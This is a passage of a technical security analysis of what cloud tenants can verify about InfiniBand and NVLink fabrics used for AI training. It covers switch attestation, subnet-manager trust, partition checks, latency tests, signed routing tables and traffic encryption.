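The switch's signature check may well prevent this attack, but an operator has no documented way to get signed proof that it did, and a tenant is in an even worse position. As proof, a signed firmware report from the forwarding chip would be more useful than further measurements of NVOS, because tenant data passes through that chip.

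### Forwarding tables, partitions and the subnet manager

Attestation can confirm which software started without showing how that software is configured. The IETF's *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* says that proving a device is authentic and has authorized software covers "just a few of the many aspects" of trustworthiness.

In the four-server fabric, the SM can change one entry on Leaf 1 so that A's packets to B go through Spine 2. It can also add D to the partition of A and B by writing a new key into D's adapter and into the table for D's port on Leaf 2. Neither change replaces a program on a switch, so the documented TPM measurements would stay the same, even though D might now be able to reach another tenant's servers.

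NVIDIA could not publish reference values for these tables as it does for firmware, because each fabric has different cables and tenants, and the forwarding tables change when a link fails. A switch could in principle sign a hash of its current tables, but the operator would have to supply the expected values and update them after every legitimate change. This seems manageable for partitions, because the operator's control software already holds the membership list. It is harder for routes when the fabric uses adaptive routing, because the switch then chooses among several ports for each packet.

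The SM usually runs on a separate server, so a switch's report doesn't cover it. NVIDIA's UFM appliance, a server sold with UFM installed, supports secure boot, but an administrator can turn it on or off, as NVIDIA's *Secure Boot Activation and Deactivation* explains. Secure boot helps keep altered low-level software off the server, but it doesn't stop someone who has the UFM password.

If the SM runs on an NVOS switch with IMA turned on, the log should include the SM's program file. It would not normally include the settings the SM reads, because NVIDIA's list of measured files covers programs, libraries and firmware. An unmodified SM could therefore load a malicious forwarding table, and the switch would still pass attestation.

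## What can a tenant verify about the fabric?

A tenant can verify very little about an InfiniBand fabric without relying on the operator. Newer switches can sign reports about their operating systems, but the tenant normally needs the operator to fetch those reports. NVIDIA's documentation doesn't describe any signed evidence of routes or partition members. Tests run from the tenant's own servers can expose some mistakes, but they can't rule out deliberate interference.

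### Six claims about the fabric

An operator could make each of these claims about Quantum-X800 switches running NVOS. IMA is an optional Linux feature that records programs as they run.

| Claim | Documented evidence | Who can get it | Signed by something the operator doesn't control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switch is genuine | TPM report, with a certificate for the signing key | Anyone with a suitable login to the switch | Yes, if the certificate leads back to NVIDIA |
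| It runs approved firmware | TPM report for the boot code and operating system; a displayed version number for the forwarding chip | Anyone with a suitable login to the switch | Boot code and operating system: yes. Forwarding chip: no |
| Servers are in the correct partitions | Tables in adapters, switches, UFM and NICo | The operator; tenants can read their own adapters' tables | No |
| Packets take the intended route | Forwarding tables and path traces | The operator | No |
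| Nobody has altered or misused the subnet manager (SM) | Configuration files, logs and secure boot settings | The operator | No, except for the program file of an SM on a switch that uses IMA |
| Nothing has changed since the switch started | IMA's log of programs; UFM's and NICo's records of settings | The operator | Programs: yes, if IMA is on. Routes and partitions: no |

An operator could also show a tenant a good score from Continuous Security Verification, but the score has no signature.

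A TPM's signature gives a tenant evidence independent of the operator only if the certificate for the TPM's key is also independent of the operator. For the NVLink switch tray, NVIDIA documents a certificate chain that ends at NVIDIA's root authority, and InfiniBand switches probably use a similar chain. But according to NVIDIA's InfiniBand manual, an administrator can also import an "owner" certificate, which could help an operator that wants to run its own certificate authority. A tenant who accepted that certificate would be relying on the operator's word again, so the tenant should ask for the original certificate.

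Even with the original certificate, the tenant has to trust NVIDIA. According to its attestation guide, NVIDIA both vouches for the devices and supplies the measurements they should report. The company also writes the firmware. This arrangement protects a tenant against an operator who alters a switch, but not against a mistake or malicious change at NVIDIA.

### Getting a report from a switch

Switches send their reports through management ports, not over the fabric. According to NVIDIA, the board controller on the NVLink tray has its own Ethernet port and the management processor has two more. Anyone requesting a report from the tray must log in. InfiniBand switches deliver TPM reports through the NVOS interface that administrators use to configure the switches.

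An operator has good reasons not to give tenants such a login. The switch carries other customers' traffic, and access to the management network could bring a hostile tenant within reach of UFM. The operator would therefore probably relay the report:

1. The tenant generates a fresh nonce and asks the operator for a report from Leaf 1.
2. The operator logs in to the switch and requests a quote with that nonce.
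3. The operator sends back the signed quote, the certificate and the TPM's event log, which lists the individual boot measurements.
4. The tenant checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce. It then recalculates the registers from the event log and compares the measurements with values it accepts.

If everything matches, the tenant knows that a TPM certified by NVIDIA signed these measurements after the tenant chose the nonce, so the operator couldn't have changed them in transit or reused an earlier report.

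However, the tenant doesn't know that the TPM is in Leaf 1. Suppose Leaf 1 has altered software and the operator keeps an unaltered switch of the same model in a storeroom. The operator can pass the nonce to the spare switch and return its answer, which will be fresh and valid. The documented boot measurements don't tie the report to a cable, a LID or the route that the tenant's packets take.

The tenant could record each switch's key and ask about any later replacement, but this wouldn't help if the spare had been answering from the beginning. An independent auditor could get much better evidence by visiting the data center, reading the certificate from each switch and following the cables to the tenant's servers, though that evidence might no longer hold if someone later moved a cable.

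The tenant also needs a complete list of the switches that could carry its packets. If the operator left Spine 2 off the list, the tenant could receive valid reports from the other three switches and learn nothing about Spine 2.

### Tests from the tenant's own servers

The simplest test is for a tenant to read the partition table in its own adapter. In the four-server fabric, A should have the keys 0x8001 and 0x7FFF. If A finds 0xFFFF in place of 0x7FFF, it is a full member of the default partition and may be able to reach other tenants. If it finds 0x8002, the operator may have failed to remove a previous customer's key. Both mistakes are plausible, so the test is worth running on every server and repeating after repairs.

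But A's table doesn't list the other members of partition 1. If the operator added D, A's table would stay the same.

The result also depends on the adapter's firmware. Adapters are better documented than switches on this point. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says that the expected measurements for ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 come with the official firmware releases. A tenant who could get a signed report from an adapter could therefore check it without the operator's reference values. Getting the report may be difficult, because the reports use MCTP, a protocol for management components inside a server, and a bare-metal provider may well not give tenants access to the server's management controller.

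If the operator uses NICo, the tenant also gets a status flag. According to NVIDIA, the flag turns true once the partitions in UFM match the ones the tenant requested. It helps the tenant tell when a server is ready, but it comes from the operator's software and is unsigned. An intruder who controlled that software could set it to true.

A tenant can also query the subnet manager (SM) for the path from A to B. The reply doesn't list the switches in between, and it isn't an independent check on the SM because the SM generates it.

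The tenant would need to send subnet management packets (SMPs) to trace the route switch by switch. Oracle blocks these in its customers' adapters, and M_Keys at protection level 2 hide a device's settings from anyone without the key. These protections stop any tenant, hostile or not, from mapping or inspecting the fabric. An operator couldn't relax them for one customer without weakening everyone else's protection.

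A tenant can also try to reach servers outside its partition. Probing other tenants' servers may break the provider's rules, and Oracle has alerts for packets with the wrong partition key. It is safer for the tenant to rent servers A and B under one account and C and D under another, then check that C can't connect to A over any partition that C belongs to. A successful connection would prove that the isolation had failed, but a failed attempt would show only that these two servers couldn't connect at that moment.

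The tenant could also look for intruders in its own partition by having A try every LID with the key 0x8001. There are at most 49,151 LIDs, so this is feasible if the operator allows it. A reply from a server that the tenant doesn't rent would be strong evidence of a problem. But D's software could ignore the attempts, so a lack of such replies wouldn't prove that the partition has no intruders.

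### Measuring delay

Delay seems a promising way to check a route, because the operator can't make packets travel faster than the equipment allows. The tenant would normally measure the round trip, since the clocks on two servers rarely agree closely enough to time one direction. At Oracle's figure of about 500 nanoseconds per switch, a packet from A to B spends 1,500 nanoseconds in Leaf 1, Spine 1 and Leaf 2. The reply spends another 1,500 in switches, for a total of 3,000. The cables and adapters add more.

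The detour through Spine 2 also crosses three switches, so the measurement can't distinguish the two routes. It might not detect altered firmware in Spine 2 either, because the firmware could send a copy of a packet out of a second port while forwarding the original without delay.

A longer detour would measurably increase the round-trip time. Suppose the fabric has a third leaf switch, and the SM sends A's packets through Leaf 1, Spine 1, Leaf 3, Spine 2 and Leaf 2. The packets now spend 5 × 500 = 2,500 nanoseconds in switches on the outward trip. If the replies keep their old route, the total switch time for the round trip rises from 3,000 to 4,000 nanoseconds.

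Ordinary traffic can also add 1,000 nanoseconds. A packet with 4,096 bytes of data takes about 41 nanoseconds to leave an 800 Gb/s port (4,096 × 8 ÷ 800), so waiting behind 24 or 25 of them adds about as much delay as the detour. The tenant can filter out most of this delay by repeating the measurement thousands of times and keeping the lowest result. Cable length is harder to rule out. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel a meter of fiber, so 200 extra meters would also add 1,000 nanoseconds.

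A low result limits how many ordinary switches the packets could have crossed, but it doesn't identify them. In a fabric with 32 equivalent spine switches, the tenant would get the same result from any of 32 routes, and any of those switches could be copying the tenant's data.

Delay is more useful for detecting a server in the middle. If D took over B's address and forwarded the gradients to the real B, each packet would cross Leaf 2 a second time and also go through D's adapter and memory. In a test described in *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, an RDMA transfer between two servers through one switch took 0.74 microseconds. The test used older 40 Gb/s Ethernet, so the figure is only a rough guide, but an extra transfer that long could noticeably raise the lowest delay.

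The tenant would need to compare against an earlier measurement taken when D was not in the middle. A lasting rise is a good reason to ask the operator for an explanation, though a repair or a new cable might well have caused it.

### Confidential GPUs on a B300 server

The best public test of the evidence available to tenants on a shared GPU fabric concerns NVLink. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) studies confidential computing, in which the hardware protects a tenant's virtual machine and GPUs from the operator's software. It mostly measures how much this protection slows language models, but one part examines what tenants could do and verify on an NVLink fabric.

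Supermicro lent the server for a limited time. It had two Intel processors, eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs and two NVSwitches, which connect GPUs over NVLink. Intel's TDX protected the virtual machines, and NVIDIA's confidential mode protected the GPUs. NVIDIA Fabric Manager ran on the host, outside the tenants' virtual machines, and set up each partition before the tenant's virtual machine started.

NVIDIA Fabric Manager offered 15 possible partitions: one with all eight GPUs, two with four, four with two and eight with one. Activating or deactivating one took 10 to 20 seconds. Yin and Wang then tested several of them:

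- A tenant with two GPUs could copy data between them over NVLink at 510 gigabytes per second.
- Two tenants with two GPUs each ran at the same time. Each could see only its own GPUs, and neither could see the host's management adapters.
- A tenant with four GPUs had a healthy fabric with all the expected links. A software problem prevented Yin and Wang from running computations on it.
- They couldn't complete the tests with all eight GPUs, because NVIDIA Fabric Manager kept outdated information about the partitions.

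These tests show that the partitions work under normal conditions. Yin and Wang didn't report any attempts to break out of a partition, so the results are weaker evidence that the partitions would contain a hostile tenant.

They also reported that a tenant could check signed evidence about its virtual machine and GPUs, including whether confidential mode was on. From inside the virtual machine, the tenant could see whether the fabric was healthy and how its GPUs were connected. It couldn't verify which NVIDIA Fabric Manager program had set up the partition, what configuration that program used, or what routing tables the NVSwitches held. They write that the fabric can be used as a confidential resource before it can be attested.

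Many of the B300 speed measurements come from single runs, and Yin and Wang had to return the hardware before they could repeat some of them. This matters less for the evidence the tenant is missing, such as a signature on the routing tables, because repeated speed tests would not provide it.

### How far the NVLink result applies to InfiniBand

Yin and Wang excluded InfiniBand from their study, so their result doesn't test it, but the two fabrics are closely related. NVIDIA (2019) explains in its Fabric Manager guide, since updated, that the newest NVSwitches share part of their design with InfiniBand switches. The NVLink subnet manager, which NVIDIA adapted from the subnet manager for its InfiniBand switches, sets the NVSwitches' routing tables. NVIDIA Fabric Manager handles the GPUs' side of the routing and the partitions.

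The tenant therefore lacks the same kind of evidence on both fabrics. The operator runs a central program that writes the tables, and the tenant can't check the program or the tables.

A wrong InfiniBand route would deliver readable gradients unless the tenant had encrypted them. A wrong NVLink route would be less serious, because confidential mode encrypts NVLink traffic and the data would stay encrypted if that protection works as intended. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that confidential mode slowed training on eight B200 GPUs by 11 to 24 percent, depending on the model and number format. They attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted communication between GPUs. They assumed the protection works and didn't try to break it.

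Tenants can get evidence about the switches in systems that use Hopper, NVIDIA's previous generation of GPUs. NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* describes a tool that verifies both the GPUs and the NVSwitches. According to NVIDIA, after the switches pass, the tool checks that the devices are connected as expected. Google Cloud's attestation interface also includes a field for an NVSwitch's report and certificates.

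The Hopper tool requires the operator to assign all eight GPUs and all four switches to one tenant, as NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* specifies. This avoids the problem of other customers' data, because no other customer uses those switches. The tenant also needs NVIDIA Fabric Manager installed.

A large AI company could ask for a similar arrangement on InfiniBand, in which it rents a whole fabric, runs its own SM and holds the switch passwords. It would then not have to trust the operator's SM. But the operator would still have physical access to the switches, and the forwarding chips still wouldn't sign their firmware. The arrangement would also be expensive for smaller customers, since nobody else could use their spare capacity.

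### Attesting the subnet manager

For NVLink, Yin and Wang suggest moving NVIDIA Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that tenants could attest. An InfiniBand operator could do the same with the subnet manager. The processor would sign a measurement of the virtual machine, and tenants would compare it with the value for an approved release.

The main obstacle is that an unaltered subnet manager still follows the operator's instructions, so the report would stay valid even if an administrator added D to the partition that A and B share.

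To prevent this, the SM would need a rule that nobody can override, such as requiring the tenant's signature before a new server joins its partition. That could work for planned additions but would be awkward for repairs, because a replacement adapter has a new GUID and the tenant might have to approve it in the middle of the night. The SM would also need a reliable way to identify the adapter, since a GUID alone isn't enough.

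The operator would also have to block every other way of changing the tables. Diagnostic tools often have copies of the M_Keys, and an administrator can log in to a managed switch directly. Even if only the attested virtual machine held the keys, a switch with altered firmware could read them in transit.

Each new release would also change the expected measurement, so tenants would need a way to accept updates quickly without accepting every program the operator chose to run. A backup SM would need the same checks, because otherwise the operator could turn off the first SM and switch to an unapproved backup.

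### Signing the tables

Yin and Wang also suggest signing the routing state. On InfiniBand, each switch could sign its forwarding and partition tables so that tenants could check what the SM had written. Tenants would then detect D's new key even if every program on the fabric was genuine.

The forwarding chip itself would have to sign the forwarding tables, or at least provide them in a way that its firmware couldn't falsify. NVIDIA doesn't document either capability for any InfiniBand switch. Having the existing TPM sign a hash of the tables as the nonce wouldn't authenticate them, because the TPM signs any nonce it receives and the operator could supply the hash of a harmless table instead.

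Other tenants' privacy is a second obstacle. A complete set of partition tables would show how many customers use the fabric and how many servers each one has. A hash tree could hide most of this. To build one for Leaf 1's four forwarding entries, the switch would hash each entry together with a secret random number, giving h₁ to h₄, and then combine the hashes in pairs:

Top = Hash(Hash(h₁ || h₂) || Hash(h₃ || h₄))

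The switch would sign only the top value. The tenant with A and B would receive its own two entries, their random numbers and the combined hash of the other two. It could use these to recalculate the top value and check the signature without learning the entries for C and D. Entries have only a few possible values, so the random numbers are there to prevent the tenant from guessing the hidden ones. For a table with 65,536 positions, the proof for one entry would need 16 hashes, or 768 bytes with SHA-384.

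Partitions are harder to verify, because the tenant needs to know that nobody else has its key. The switch could arrange this tree by partition number, with one position for each of the 32,768 partitions and a list of member ports at each position. Leaf 2's list for partition 1 should contain only port 1, where B is. If the SM added D, the list would contain ports 1 and 2. The tenant would need its partition's list from every switch that has servers attached, even if none of those servers are its own. That would reveal roughly how large the fabric is, which the operator might consider confidential.

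A signed table can also be out of date a moment later. If the tenant requests a report every 60 seconds and the SM diverts the tenant's packets for 10 seconds at a random time, the chance that a report shows the detour is 10 ÷ 60, or one in six. An operator who relays the requests could reduce that chance to zero by restoring the normal route before passing each request to the switch.

### Keeping a log of changes

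A log could reveal short detours. Each time the SM wrote to a table, the switch would record the change and extend a register, as a TPM does when it measures a program. The 10-second detour would leave at least two entries, one for the change and one for the change back. As with IMA's log, a verifier would notice if someone deleted them. The report would also need a signed count of restarts, since restarting the switch might clear the register.

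Even for a complete rewrite of the simulated fabric with 11,664 servers, storing one SHA-384 hash for each of the 336,960 SMPs would take only about 16 megabytes. Explaining the entries would be harder. Routes change when a cable fails or an administrator adds a server, so the tenant would see many legitimate changes and need a reason for each one. The operator would supply most of those reasons, so a detour that looked like a response to a broken cable could easily pass as legitimate.

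With adaptive routing, the log could list the ports the switch was allowed to use, but recording which port each packet took would be impractical.

The log would also reveal information about other tenants. Even if a hash tree hid each entry's contents, the timing could show when another tenant added servers or left. The operator could publish entries late or in batches, but then tenants would learn of an attack later.

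If the subnet manager (SM), rather than the switches, kept the log, an intruder in the SM could leave out a change or show each tenant a different version. Tenants could detect different versions by comparing the latest signed values with one another, but they couldn't detect a change that the SM had never recorded.

### Encrypting traffic between servers

If A and B encrypted and authenticated their traffic with keys that only the tenant held, the tenant would no longer need to verify the switches, routes, partitions or SM to keep its gradients confidential. D couldn't read any packets it received, and B would reject altered packets and, with a suitable protocol, replayed ones. This would protect confidentiality and integrity better than any signed table, though the tenant would have to give up SHARP. Encryption would still expose which servers communicate and the size and timing of their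 transfers, and the operator could still delay or drop packets. It also wouldn't protect data inside the servers, where someone who controlled the hardware or stole the keys could read it.

Encrypting traffic at InfiniBand speeds is difficult. *Securing InfiniBand Traffic with BlueField-2 Data Processing Units* (2022) notes that many encryption methods run in the operating system, which RDMA bypasses. The datasheet for NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 adapter lists hardware acceleration for the encryption protocols IPsec, TLS and PSP. But ordinary InfiniBand RDMA packets don't use the Internet Protocol that IPsec protects, so the list doesn't show that the adapter can encrypt them. Training software could encrypt the gradients before giving them to the adapter, but this would take some computing time.

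If a switch encrypts a tenant's traffic, it holds the keys, so the tenant still has to trust it. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* tested encryption on a programmable Ethernet switch, using software to load the keys, and reached at most 1.9 Gb/s with 128-byte packets. The simple form of encryption it used turned identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks, so an eavesdropper could recognize patterns.

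Confidential computing would protect the keys and data inside each server, but it makes InfiniBand much slower on current systems. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode prevents the adapter from reading GPU memory directly, so the data has to pass through the processor. In their tests, this limited each GPU to about 10 gigabytes per second, while an 800 Gb/s InfiniBand port can carry 100 gigabytes per second. Yin and Wang reached 34 to 40 gigabytes per second by using several processes at once.

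A newer standard called TDISP could remove this detour by letting a confidential virtual machine use the GPU and the network adapter directly. Asad and Grunseid say the hardware and drivers they tested don't support it yet. TDISP protects the connection between a virtual machine and a device in the same server, so the tenant would still have to encrypt the gradients before they reached the first switch.
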